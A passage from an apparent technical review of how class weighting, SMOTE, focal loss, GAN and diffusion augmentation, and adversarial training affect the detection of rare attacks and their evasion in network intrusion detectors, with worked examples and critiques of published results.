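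Class weights can depend on loss as well as class size. In *Group & Reweight*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2024) first train a network without any correction for imbalance. They put each class with an F1 near zero in its own group and use a clustering algorithm to sort the remaining classes into groups of similar size. During the main training, they shift weight towards the groups with the highest loss. They report better results than earlier methods on small classes and comparable results on large ones. But mislabelled flows also keep a class's loss high, so this method may give the most weight to the classes with the worst labels.

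### The cost in false alarms

In the earlier example with one feature and 1,000 benign flows for every attack, suppose an attack counts *w* times as much as a benign flow. The threshold is then

$$x = 2 + \frac{\ln(1000/w)}{4}$$

| Weight of an attack | Threshold | Detection rate | Detection rate after a shift of 0.5 | Benign flows flagged | False alarms per attack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
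| 1 | 3.73 | 60.8% | 41.0% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 80.2% | 63.6% | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 92.3% | 82.2% | 0.50% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 2.3% | 23 |

Full weighting makes the detector much harder to evade, but only about 4% of its alarms are then genuine, compared with 86% without weighting. The first tenfold increase in weight raises the detection rate by 19 percentage points and adds less than one false alarm per attack. The last tenfold increase adds 18 false alarms per attack and raises the detection rate by five points, although the gain is 11 points against shifted attacks.

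An operator could reproduce every row of this table by moving the alarm threshold, without retraining. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this detector catches 95% of unshifted attacks and 88% of shifted ones, regardless of the weights used in training. Higher recall after resampling is therefore weak evidence of a better detector unless both versions have the same false-alarm rate.

Equal class weights favour alarms even more when there are many attack classes. With nine attack classes and one benign class, benign traffic has a tenth of the total weight, so the detector trains as if attacks outnumbered benign flows nine to one.

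### Interpolated flows

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new flows instead of copies. It picks a flow *x*<sub>i</sub> from the rare class and one of its nearest neighbours *x*<sub>j</sub> in the same class, often from the closest five. It then places a synthetic flow at a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{new} = x_i + \lambda (x_j - x_i), \quad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

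The synthetic flows fill gaps inside the class, so they give a decision tree a broader region to label as an attack than copies would. They do not extend the class outwards, whereas an attacker moves flows out of the class and towards benign traffic. If two attacks lie on the same side of a straight boundary, so does every point between them, and none is closer to the boundary than the nearer attack. Adding these points therefore does not move the straight boundary with the largest margin.

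A large set of synthetic examples can still have little variety. In *Improving IoT Intrusion Detection Through SMOTE-Based Oversampling and Extended Multi-Model Evaluation*, Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026) used the power consumption of small computers to classify attacks on them. They used SMOTE to expand one class from 115 training examples to 47,931. With five neighbours per example, all 47,816 synthetic examples lie on at most 575 line segments between real examples.

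A line between two attacks can also pass through another class. Parkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026) warn in *ST-GAT* that synthetic points there act as wrong labels. Suppose a rare class has nine flows from one attack tool and four from another, with benign traffic in between. Each of the four has only three others from its own tool, so at least two of its five nearest neighbours in the class come from the other tool. Some of the synthetic attacks then land among benign flows.

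Interpolation can break the arithmetic rules that genuine flows obey. Suppose one flow carries 1,000 bytes in 1 second, a rate of 1,000 bytes per second, and another carries 3,000 bytes in 10 seconds, a rate of 300. The point halfway between them has 2,000 bytes, a duration of 5.5 seconds and a rate of 650 bytes per second, but the actual rate for those bytes and that duration is about 364. Interpolation can also produce fractional counts, such as 3.5 packets from flows of three and four. The usual encoding gives each network service its own yes-or-no column, so a synthetic connection can be half web browsing and half file transfer.

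SMOTE preserves some relationships between features. A total still equals the sum of its parts, and a mean stays between its minimum and maximum. If SMOTE is applied to the logarithms of the features instead, rates stay consistent with the features they are computed from, but totals no longer equal the sum of their parts.

A detector can learn to recognise these flaws. A tree that isolates packet counts between 3.1 and 3.9 finds only synthetic attacks, which improves its training score but does not help it detect real attacks. One could round the counts and recompute the rates after interpolation, as Zaro did with his perturbed flows, but the resulting flows might still not match any real attack.

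Several variants of SMOTE concentrate on the edge of the rare class. Borderline-SMOTE starts only from rare-class flows whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes, and ADASYN creates more synthetic flows around those with more neighbours from other classes. SMOTE-ENN and SMOTE-Tomek apply ordinary SMOTE and then delete flows whose labels conflict with those of their neighbours.

Borderline-SMOTE and ADASYN focus on the edge of the attack class, which can push the boundary further out and helps if the flows there are real attacks. But to the extent that the empty web-attack flows in the public CIC-IDS2017 files resemble benign traffic, both methods would create more synthetic samples from them than from the real attacks.

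### Focal loss

Focal loss gives more influence to flows that the detector still gets wrong, whatever their class. Sutradhar and Venkatesh (2026), in *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD*, write it as

$$FL(p_t) = -(1 - p_t)^{\gamma} \log(p_t)$$

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the softmax share of the true class. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss. With γ = 1.5, a flow whose true class already has a share of 0.99 keeps only 0.1% of its ordinary loss, while a flow at 0.1 keeps 85%. Most benign flows are easy to classify, so their combined influence shrinks.

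The focal loss formula contains no class sizes, and in the ideal case focal loss does not move the boundary. Where a flow is equally likely to be benign or an attack, the expected loss is symmetric between the two classes and is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half. The boundary in the one-feature example therefore stays at 3.73 for any γ. Some versions of focal loss add class weights, which do move the boundary. Focal loss can still help a real network, because easy benign flows may otherwise dominate training before the network has learned to recognise the rare class.

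None of these methods adds information about attacks that are missing from the training data, such as those from another tool.

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) write in *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* that ordinary classifiers perform poorly with few labelled attacks, while anomaly detectors, which learn only what benign traffic looks like, raise too many false alarms. Their network trains on groups of three flows and learns to place two flows of the same class closer together than flows of different classes. They report that it is competitive with other methods when trained on ten examples of each attack class. Although ten flows can form many such groups, the network still trains on only ten examples of the attack.

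### Results on unperturbed traffic

Sutradhar and Venkatesh trained a neural network on NSL-KDD using focal loss with γ = 1.5, without oversampling and then with five oversampling methods. The counts in this table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Oversampling | U2R found (of 50) | Wrongly labelled U2R | U2R F1 | R2L found (of 750) | Wrongly labelled R2L | R2L F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
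| None | 31 | 8 | 69.7% | 603 | 72 | 84.6% |
| SMOTE | 42 | 123 | 39.1% | 713 | 316 | 80.2% |
| Borderline-SMOTE | 41 | 59 | 54.7% | 718 | 389 | 77.3% |
| ADASYN | 45 | 206 | 29.9% | 630 | 584 | 64.2% |
| SMOTE-ENN | 43 | 190 | 30.4% | 718 | 462 | 74.4% |
| SMOTE-Tomek | 42 | 155 | 34.0% | 714 | 408 | 76.3% |

They conclude that focal loss is sufficient and that oversampling overcorrects. By F1 score this is true, but SMOTE also found 11 more U2R attacks, at a cost of 115 more wrong labels. For R2L it found 110 more attacks and added 244 wrong labels. This is what one would expect if SMOTE mainly moves the boundary and focal loss leaves the class ratio in place. A defender who can tolerate more alarms might prefer SMOTE. (Some of the wrongly labelled records may be other attacks, in which case they are not false alarms.)

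It is uncertain how much leaving out SMOTE helps, because the paper reports two U2R F1 scores for SMOTE with γ = 1.5: 39.1% in one table and 56.2% in another. With the higher score, the advantage of leaving out SMOTE shrinks from 31 percentage points to 13.

It is also unclear whether focal loss improved on ordinary loss. The baseline that supposedly uses ordinary loss and no oversampling has exactly the same scores as a run trained on SMOTE data. In another table, a network with ordinary loss has an R2L F1 of 89.5%, which is higher than any result with focal loss. Among the runs on SMOTE data, raising γ from 0 to 2 improved U2R precision from 31% to 44% but reduced recall from 90% to 82%, although according to the abstract, focal loss improves recall on rare classes.

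The test set is also easier than the official one. Its class sizes match a fifth of NSL-KDD's training and test files combined, so Sutradhar and Venkatesh probably merged the two files and split them again. The official test file contains attack types that never appear in the training file. Merging the files puts most of these types into the training data, so the results are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar variants.

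Parkar and colleagues compared class weights with resampling on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using a network that classifies windows of 20 consecutive flows. Their resampling method draws windows at random so that each class appears about equally often, which repeats rare windows and skips many benign ones. Averaged over three runs, macro-F1 was 0.967 with inverse-frequency weights and 0.944 with resampling. For a second network, it was 0.964 with weights and 0.935 with resampling.

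Both methods give the classes equal influence on average, so the difference probably comes from which examples the network trains on. The training set contains about 14 Slowloris windows. If each pass draws as many windows as the training set holds, resampling trains the network on each Slowloris window about 60 times and on fewer than one in seven benign windows. With class weights, the network trains on every benign window in each pass. Parkar and colleagues likewise suggest that resampling led the network to memorise noise in the rare classes and train on less varied benign traffic.

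The result depends heavily on the three Slowloris windows in the test set, since missing one lowers macro-F1 by two percentage points, nearly the whole gap between the methods. Parkar and colleagues also removed the four rarest classes, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and did not test the network without correction. Their experiment therefore favours weighting over resampling but doesn't show how much either helps. Even in the best run with weighting, a quarter of the windows labelled as infiltration were benign.

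Shahzad and colleagues report a small gain from SMOTE on the power-consumption data, with micro-F1 (which here equals accuracy) rising from 0.9963 to 0.9989. Adjacent windows share 59 of their 60 readings, and the split between training and test data appears to have been random. If so, many test windows have near-copies in the training set, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

### Tests under evasion

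Few studies seem to compare the same detector with and without resampling under evasion. *Strengthening intrusion detection system for adversarial attacks* (Pimsarn, Boongoen and colleagues, 2022) did so with 10,805 legitimate connections and 162 direct attacks on vulnerable network services. The detectors were then tested on 478 attacks that another research team had disguised by delaying, dropping, duplicating, reordering or splitting packets. The disguised attacks were real traffic, so they avoid the problem of impossible flows. But the disguises were not designed to fool a particular detector, so an attacker who could query the detector might evade it more often.

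Their own method undersamples the legitimate connections. It clusters them 150 times, varying the number of clusters and the subset of features, then pools the cluster centres and selects as many as there are attacks. The best version prefers centres that lie far from one another and from the attacks. This should preserve more of the variety in legitimate traffic than random deletion does. The table shows the share of disguised attacks that four types of classifier detected.

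| Training data | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 81.2% | 36.4% | 15.7% | 63.2% | 49.1% |
| SMOTE | 79.1% | 35.6% | 16.3% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Random undersampling | 80.8% | 36.0% | 16.9% | 63.8% | 49.4% |
| Undersampling with one clustering | 82.6% | 38.5% | 17.8% | 65.3% | 51.0% |
| Undersampling with many clusterings | 85.1% | 40.4% | 19.7% | 67.8% | 53.2% |

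The choice of classifier mattered far more than the resampling method. Pimsarn and colleagues say that SMOTE reduced detection of disguised attacks to 47.9%, which they attribute to overfitting. However, their results for the four classifiers average 49.0%, almost the same as without resampling. SMOTE lowered detection for two and raised it for the other two, so there is little evidence that it helped or hurt.

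Undersampling with many clusterings improved detection by about four points for every classifier. It did so without extra false alarms, flagging 0.08% of legitimate connections compared with 0.09% for unchanged data and 0.17% for random undersampling. The gain is still modest, since the detectors missed nearly half of the disguised attacks on average. (All the rates in the table correspond to whole numbers of the 478 attacks, which is unlikely for averages over hundreds of runs, so they may be rounded or come from single runs.)

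A method can detect more disguised attacks without making the disguises less effective if it detects more attacks overall. Undersampling with many clusterings detected 89.4% of direct attacks and 53.2% of disguised ones, compared with 81.5% and 49.4% for random undersampling. With both methods, the detection rate for disguised attacks was about 60% of the rate for direct ones. If the disguised attacks would have been as easy to detect as the direct ones without their disguises, the attack success rate was about 40% for both methods. The clustering method seems to have improved recall in general rather than resistance to evasion.

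The attack success rate can rise even when a remedy helps the detector catch more perturbed attacks. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 attacks and perturbation hides six of them, giving an attack success rate of 10%. After oversampling, it catches 85 and perturbation hides 20, giving a rate of about 24%. The detector now catches 65 perturbed attacks instead of 54, but the rate is higher because the newly detected attacks lie close to the decision boundary and are easy to push back across it. A fair comparison would report the detection rate over all perturbed attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate, along with the attack success rate for the attacks that both versions detected before perturbation.

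Raj and colleagues used both oversampling and class weights and still report that rare classes became undetectable under attack, but they did not compare their detector with one trained without these corrections.

Pimsarn and colleagues also reduced the number of training attacks from 162 to 122, 81 and 41. All the methods they compared in this test, including their own, became worse at detecting disguised attacks. They suggest that with so few attacks it may be better to collect more examples.

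## Synthetic rare-class traffic from generative models

Copying, weighting and interpolation all rely on the few attacks already in the training set. A generative model instead estimates how the features of an attack class are distributed and draws new flows from that estimate. If the estimate is good, some of the new flows lie closer to benign traffic than any recorded attack, which could push the decision boundary outwards, but with a poor estimate the detector trains on unrealistic attacks.

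### Training a generator on one attack class

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into a list of flow features. The discriminator *D* receives a flow and outputs the probability that it is real. Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues (2017), in *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks*, write the two opposing objectives as

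$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

To enlarge the web-attack class, a researcher trains the generator and discriminator on real web attacks alone. Each training round first adjusts the discriminator to separate real web attacks from generated ones, then adjusts the generator to raise the discriminator's output for generated flows. After training, the researcher feeds new random numbers to the generator, labels the resulting flows as web attacks and adds them to the detector's training set.

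If *p*(*x*) is the density of real web attacks and *q*(*x*) is the density of generated ones, the best possible discriminator outputs *p*/(*p* + *q*). The output is 0.5 where the two densities match and 0.67 where the generator produces half as many flows as it should.

Hjelm and colleagues developed the boundary-seeking GAN mainly for discrete data such as text, where an ordinary generator receives no useful gradient. The method converts the discriminator's output into a weight, *w* = *D*/(1 − *D*). For continuous data, the generator minimises (ln *w*)², which is zero at *D* = 0.5 and reaches 4.8 at both 0.1 and 0.9. This steers the generator towards samples that the discriminator scores near 0.5, whereas an ordinary generator's loss keeps falling as *D* rises. On images, the main benefit was more stable training. Hjelm and colleagues obtained faces of similar quality without the new objective,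 as long as they regularised the discriminator.

The boundary in the name separates real samples from generated ones, not attacks from benign traffic. A discriminator trained only on web attacks has no benign flows in its training data. A sample is ambiguous if the discriminator cannot distinguish it from a real web attack, and such a sample may lie in the middle of the class.

### Wider margins and blurred classes

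In the earlier example of a network that fits every training flow, 100,000 benign flows came from N(0,1) and 100 attacks from N(8,1), and the boundary lay near 4.9. Suppose a generator learns the attack distribution perfectly and adds 1,000 attack flows. The lowest attack value then falls from about 5.5 to 4.8, and the boundary moves to about 4.6. If every attack shifts by 2 towards benign traffic, the detector catches about 92% of them instead of 86%. SMOTE could not move the boundary this way, because it only creates flows between real ones.

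However, 100 attacks are too few to estimate reliably how often values below 5 occur, so the generator has to extrapolate. If it overestimates the standard deviation by 50%, the lowest value among its 1,000 flows is about 3.1, and about 85 benign flows have higher values. A network that fits all these labels has to classify some regions within benign traffic as attacks, which causes false alarms. If the generator only memorises the 100 real attacks, the decision boundary stays where it was.

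Generated flows also lower the class ratio, but this helps only if they resemble real attacks. Generated flows that lie elsewhere in feature space do not change the class balance near the real attacks, however many are added.

### A boundary-seeking GAN on CIC-IDS2017

In *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, Basuki and Kurniasih (2026) used boundary-seeking GANs to enlarge three rare classes and to test robustness. Their detector is a TabTransformer, a neural network in which the representation of each feature depends on all the other features. They merged the labels of the public CIC-IDS2017 files into eight classes and set aside 20% of each class for testing before training any generator. They then cut the benign training flows to 200,000 but kept all 454,265 benign test flows.

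| Class | Real training flows | Full GAN version | Mixed version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DoS | 201,378 | 201,378 | 201,378 |
| Benign | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Port scan | 127,043 | 127,043 | 127,043 |
| Distributed DoS | 102,420 | 102,420 | 102,420 |
| Password guessing | 11,066 | 11,066 | 11,066 |
| Web attack | 1,744 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Botnet | 1,565 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Infiltration | 29 | 6,000 | 500 |

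The paper describes its generators as producing flows near the boundary between benign and malicious traffic, but this does not follow from training each generator on a single attack class. It also describes the weight *w* as emphasising ambiguous samples, but *w* rises from 1 at *D* = 0.5 to 9 at *D* = 0.9, so it favours samples that look real.

The paper checks its generators using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. The distance was about 0.9 for botnet traffic and web attacks, which the paper considers acceptable, and 8.62 for infiltration, where the generator had failed. The mixed version replaced this generator with copies of real infiltration flows plus Gaussian noise, which reduced the distance to 0.033. The paper's main result comes from the full version, which kept the failed generator's 5,971 flows.

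| Class | Test flows | F1, no augmentation | F1, full GAN version | F1, mixed version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web attack | 436 | 0.293 | 0.611 | 0.502 |
| Botnet | 391 | 0.521 | 0.590 | 0.579 |
| Infiltration | 7 | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Macro-F1, all eight classes | – | 0.830 | 0.865 | 0.850 |

Macro-F1 rose from 82.96% to 86.50%. Web attacks added 4.0 percentage points and botnet traffic 0.9, while infiltration subtracted 1.3. The scores imply that the detector found six of the seven infiltration flows with and without augmentation, and that the infiltration loss came from only two more false labels, an increase from one to three.

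With the full GAN version, the detector found 413 of the 436 web attacks but also mislabelled about 504 other flows as web attacks. The F1 score before augmentation is consistent with anything from 75 web attacks found with no false labels to all 436 found with 2,100 false labels. The second is probably closer to the truth, because overall accuracy rose from 99.26% to 99.61% with augmentation. That is about 2,000 fewer errors, far more than the number of web attacks in the test set. Augmentation may therefore have helped mainly by reducing false labels, which would be unexpected if it simply expanded the region labelled web attack.

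Chance may also account for part of the gain. The full and mixed versions both enlarged the web-attack class to 6,000 flows with the same kind of generator, yet their F1 scores for that class differ by 11 points. The generator with the smaller Wasserstein distance (0.574, compared with 0.905) gave the worse result. Repeated runs would show how much such scores vary, but Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, found them in only 6.9% of 231 experimental publications on GANs for defence.

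The other detectors in the study gained little. Macro-F1 changed from 96.08% to 96.14% for a random forest, from 95.91% to 95.79% for a decision tree, and by less than one point for two simpler neural networks. The two tree-based detectors used class weights, but Basuki and Kurniasih did not train a TabTransformer with class weights, or with web attacks copied until there were 6,000. Either test would show whether the generator does more than reduce the class imbalance.

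Most flows labelled as web attacks in the public files are the empty connections that Engelen and colleagues later removed, so a generator that imitates the class accurately will produce mostly empty connections.

### How many attacks a generator needs

According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks for Intrusion Detection Systems*, most of the studies it covers report better results for rare classes with GANs than with simple oversampling methods such as SMOTE. The benefit seems to depend on how many real attacks are available. In *AER-DCWGAN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one GAN on all classes of a dataset, with the class label as an additional input, and repeated their main experiments with five random seeds. The table combines some of their results with those of Basuki and Kurniasih.

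| Class | Study | Real training flows | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infiltration | Basuki and Kurniasih | 29 | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| Infiltration | Wang and colleagues | 29 at most | 0.364 | 0.615 |
| U2R | Wang and colleagues | 52 at most | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| R2L | Wang and colleagues | 995 at most | 0.501 | 0.823 |
| Botnet | Basuki and Kurniasih | 1,565 | 0.521 | 0.590 |
| Web attack | Basuki and Kurniasih | 1,744 | 0.293 | 0.611 |

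Detection of R2L, with up to 995 records, improved greatly, but recall for U2R, with up to 52, remained low at 27%. The infiltration scores again depend on seven test flows, and the increase Wang and colleagues report could come from detecting four of them instead of two. The table suggests that a few dozen flows are too few and about a thousand can be enough, but it doesn't show where between them the threshold lies. The classes also differ in how varied their attacks are, which may matter as much as their size.

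Part of the problem is that Basuki and Kurniasih's 29 flows have 78 features each but can vary in at most 28 independent directions. The training data contain no variation in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 50, so any variation the generator produces there has no basis in the data. The generator also has more than 26,000 weights, while the 29 flows contain only 2,262 numbers. It could in principle memorise them, although the large Wasserstein distance shows that it did not.

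Adding synthetic flows to a class does not always improve its detection. On CIC-IDS2017, Wang and colleagues report that F1 rose from 0.952 to 0.983 for web attacks but fell from 0.828 to 0.817 for botnet traffic. Botnet recall rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.771, so precision must have dropped, from about 91% to 87%. This is a small example of generated flows making a class harder to distinguish from similar ones. Wang and colleagues also started from a much higher web-attack F1 than Basuki and Kurniasih, whose large gain from 0.293 partly reflects a weak baseline.

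To limit blurring, Wang and colleagues kept a generated flow only if a separate classifier, trained on real data, assigned it the intended label with a confidence above 0.8. Without this filter, macro-F1 on NSL-KDD fell from 0.763 to 0.752. The filter probably also discards the flows nearest the boundary, which are the most likely to help against evasion. They did not test evasion, and they say they did not check for memorised flows or for flows that would be impossible in real traffic.

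Generators reproduce common classes better than rare ones. *PHANTOM* (2025) trained a detector entirely on generated attacks and tested it on real ones. The detector's average score was 98% with classes weighted by size, but only 77% with all classes weighted equally.

### Testing a detector on its own generator's flows

Basuki and Kurniasih report that every detector without augmentation lost 100% of its performance under attack, while nearly all the augmented ones held steady or improved. Their measure, the performance drop rate, is

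$$PDR = \frac{F1_{clean} - F1_{adversarial}}{F1_{clean}} \times 100\%$$

The second F1 score is calculated on a test set in which new flows from the GAN replace a class's real flows. The generated flows carry the class's label because a generator trained on that class produced them. The test does not perturb real attack flows or set a perturbation budget, and nothing shows that the generated flows would carry out an attack.

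A 100% drop means an F1 of zero, so the unaugmented detectors recognised none of the generated flows. The drops reported for the augmented TabTransformer match the following counts exactly, assuming the false labels stayed the same.

| Class | Real flows recognised | Generated flows recognised | Reported drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web attack | 413 of 436 | 436 of 436 | −3.80% |
| Botnet | 281 of 391 | 391 of 391 | −24.75% |
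| Infiltration | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | −9.80% |

The detector thus recognised every generated flow, including those from the failed infiltration generator, but missed more than a quarter of the real botnet flows. It had learned to identify the generator's output. The mixed version confirms this, because its detector trained on noisy copies of infiltration flows instead of generated ones, and infiltration is the only class in which it no longer scored 100%.

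The generated flows seem to differ greatly from real attacks. The random forest without augmentation has a macro-F1 of 96.08%, so its F1 cannot be below 0.69 for any class. It therefore recognised real flows from all three rare classes, but none of the generated ones. The Wasserstein distances also support this. If they are averages over standardised features, as the value for the noisy copies suggests, a distance of 0.9 means an average feature is off by nearly a standard deviation of the whole dataset. This difference could explain why the generated flows barely changed the forest's results on real attacks.

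The drop rate even rewards detectors that miss real attacks. The multilayer perceptron, the deeper of the two simpler neural networks, has the most negative value, −337.5% for infiltration. This matches a detector that found one of the seven real flows and all seven generated ones. Basuki and Kurniasih attribute the perceptron's extreme values to memorising the generator and the TabTransformer's milder ones to generalisation. But the counts are consistent with both networks recognising every generated infiltration flow and differing only in how many real ones they missed.

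Their second test adds Gaussian noise to benign flows and counts false alarms. With noise of 0.1 standard deviations, augmentation raised the TabTransformer's false-alarm rate from 2.39% to 2.92%. They call the difference negligible, but on 454,265 benign flows it means about 2,400 more false alarms, almost three times the number of rare attacks in the test set. The random forest's rate stayed at zero, but the decision tree's rose from 11% to 49%, which suggests that training on generated flows can place attack regions close to benign traffic.

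Basuki and Kurniasih recommend that future work use an independent generator or a standard attack such as FGSM or PGD. Their results do not yet show that augmentation makes evasion harder.

### What an independent attack would have to show

A convincing test would modify real web attacks from the test set, changing only features that an attacker can influence, within a stated budget. It would compute the changes separately for each detector, because the changes that work best against the unaugmented detector may not work best against the augmented one. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues set similar requirements for claims of robustness, and note that a detector that resists one fixed generator may not resist an attacker who adapts.

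A test of the generator should train the same detector on four versions of the data: the original, one with copied attacks, one with noisy copies and one with generated attacks. The last three should have the same class sizes. If the generated attacks gave a higher detection rate over all perturbed web attacks at the same false-alarm rate, the generator would have contributed something that copies cannot. With 436 web-attack test flows, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a moderate gain would be visible. Seven infiltration flows are too few to show whether the generator helps with that class.

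No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to enlarge a rare attack class with a GAN, a diffusion model or a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses data and generates new examples from the compressed form) and then report results for that class under adversarial attack. Research on class imbalance is largely separate from research on adversarial robustness. Of the 289 publications that Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues reviewed, 44 mainly concern augmentation, and 38 of those address scarce or imbalanced data. Another 21 mainly concern resistance to adversarial attacks.

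Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Diff-DDoS* by training and testing with different generators. They use counts of text messages, calls and internet use in 81 cells of Milan's mobile network, rather than flows. Their generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data in many small steps and can then turn pure noise into new records. They trained it on normal activity only, then created attacks by raising or lowering the relevant counts.

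On simulated floods of text messages, a detector trained with the diffusion model reached an F1 of 100%, while one trained with CTGAN, a GAN for tabular data, reached 47.3%. The test attacks came from the diffusion model, so the first detector had the same advantage as in Basuki and Kurniasih's test. A detector can do very badly when the attacks come from another generator, as the CTGAN result shows. For attacks that suppress calls, however, the best detector trained on gradient-based perturbations did about as well as the diffusion-trained one, so the training and test attacks do not always need to come from the same generator.

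Hussain and colleagues found that detectors trained on cruder simulated attacks lost between 47% and 100% of their F1 score on attacks generated by a diffusion model. Part of this drop occurred because the new attacks were much weaker as well as more realistic. The crude floods multiplied text messages by 169.5, while the new ones multiplied them by only two to five. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare classes, because each simulated attack affected 40 of the 81 cells.

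Other studies test generated data on attacks absent from training, which measures generalisation rather than evasion. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026) tested five neural networks on R2L attacks from NSL-KDD after training them without any R2L examples. The table shows the AUC, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

| Detector | Original training data | With GAN-generated data |
|---|---:|---:|
| CNN | 76.9% | 76.6% |
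| Fully connected network | 55.1% | 60.0% |
| LSTM | 65.1% | 57.4% |
| CNN with two-directional LSTM | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| CNN with LSTM | 78.2% | 78.4% |

The average fell by 0.4 points, and most changes were smaller than the variation between runs. All five detectors improved on unfamiliar port scans and other probes, by an average of three points. Generated examples of known attacks may help with some unfamiliar attacks, but there is no sign of a consistent benefit for R2L.

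Diffusion models have so far produced good results mainly on unperturbed traffic. *Diffusion-Driven Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Enhanced DoS/DDoS Attack Classification* (2026) reports that its baseline labelled many rare attacks as benign, that using SMOTE caught more of them but added false alarms, and that using a diffusion model separated the classes almost perfectly. Evidence that generated data can improve robustness comes from image recognition. The survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes a study in that field that used diffusion-generated images in adversarial training, but presents this only as a possibility for intrusion detection.

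## Adversarial training when classes are unequal

Adversarial training perturbs training flows so that the detector misclassifies them, then trains the detector on the perturbed flows with their original labels. Unlike a GAN, it targets the detector's current weaknesses and updates its examples as the detector changes. It is the most widely used defence against small perturbations, but when class sizes are unequal it can leave a rare class less robust than ordinary training does.

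### The min-max objective

With the budget written out, the objective that Wu and colleagues give for adversarial training is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing each feature by at most ε. Finding it exactly is impractical for a large neural network, so training approximates it with PGD. Each round takes a small batch of examples, perturbs each one to raise the current network's loss, and then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. With ten PGD steps, a round needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as a round of ordinary training.

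The outer average runs over all training flows, so each class counts in proportion to its size π<sub>k</sub>:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_k \pi_k \, \mathbb{E}_{x \mid k}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, k)\right]$$

If Zaro's 80,000 benign flows and 72 web attacks were the only training data, lowering the average benign loss by 0.001 would improve the objective as much as lowering the average web-attack loss by 1.1.

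Ordinary training weights the classes in the same way as adversarial training, but most benign flows soon have a loss near zero and stop influencing the network. In adversarial training, PGD keeps pushing benign flows towards the attacks, so more of them retain a high loss and the benign class has even more influence.

### The Gaussian example with perturbed training data

In the earlier example with one feature, benign traffic follows N(0,1) and attacks follow N(4,1). Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 moves both classes towards each other, so the detector trains as if their means were 0.5 and 3.5. The distance between the means shrinks from 4 to 3, which increases the effect of the imbalance ratio *r* on the threshold:

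$$x = 2 + \frac{\ln r}{4 - 2\epsilon}$$

At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold is 4.30, beyond the mean of the attacks. The table compares ordinary and adversarial training at a ratio typical of image experiments (50), the ratio used so far, and the ratio for web attacks in the cleaned CIC-IDS2017 data (13,800).

| Imbalance ratio | Training | Threshold | Detection rate | Detection rate after a shift of 0.5 |
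|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | Ordinary | 2.98 | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| 50 | Adversarial | 3.30 | 75.7% | 57.8% |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 3.73 | 60.8% | 41.0% |
| 1,000 | Adversarial | 4.30 | 38.1% | 21.1% |
| 13,800 | Ordinary | 4.38 | 35.1% | 18.9% |
| 13,800 | Adversarial | 5.18 | 12.0% | 4.7% |

Adversarial training at 1,000 to 1 gives the same threshold as ordinary training at 10,000 to 1, but it still achieves its objective of reducing total errors when both classes are perturbed. Under that perturbation, the threshold from ordinary training at 1,000 to 1 produces 0.63 false alarms and 0.59 missed attacks for every attack in the data, a total of 1.22 errors. The adversarial threshold produces 0.07 false alarms and 0.79 missed attacks, a total of 0.86.

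Cho and colleagues prove that adversarial training has this effect for any number of equally informative features, provided that ε is less than half the distance between the class means. They also tested it on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. With perturbations of 2/255 of the brightness scale, the adversarially trained network was more accurate overall, but the ordinary network was more accurate on the rarest images. Perturbations are usually four times as large, and adversarial training cannot do worse at that size because ordinary networks classify no images correctly.

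Equal class weights remove the term ln *r* and return the threshold to 2 for every ε. Ordinary training with equal weights also puts the threshold at 2, so adversarial training then makes no difference in this example.

Adversarial training helps when a detector could rely on either strong or weak features. Suppose that, besides the one strong feature, the flows have 40 independent features, and attacks differ from benign traffic by only 0.6 standard deviations in each. Ordinary training uses these weak features because they are informative together. But an attacker can shift each by 0.5 standard deviations, most of the way to the benign mean. Adversarial training gives them no weight and relies on the strong feature. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers: if the training budget lies between the strengths of the weak and strong features,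 each round shifts weight from weak to strong features.

The next table shows the results at a ratio of 1,000.

| Training | Class weights | Detection rate | After a shift of 0.5 in every feature | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | None | 93.4% | 15.0% | 0.003% |
| Adversarial | None | 38.1% | 21.1% | 0.0008% |
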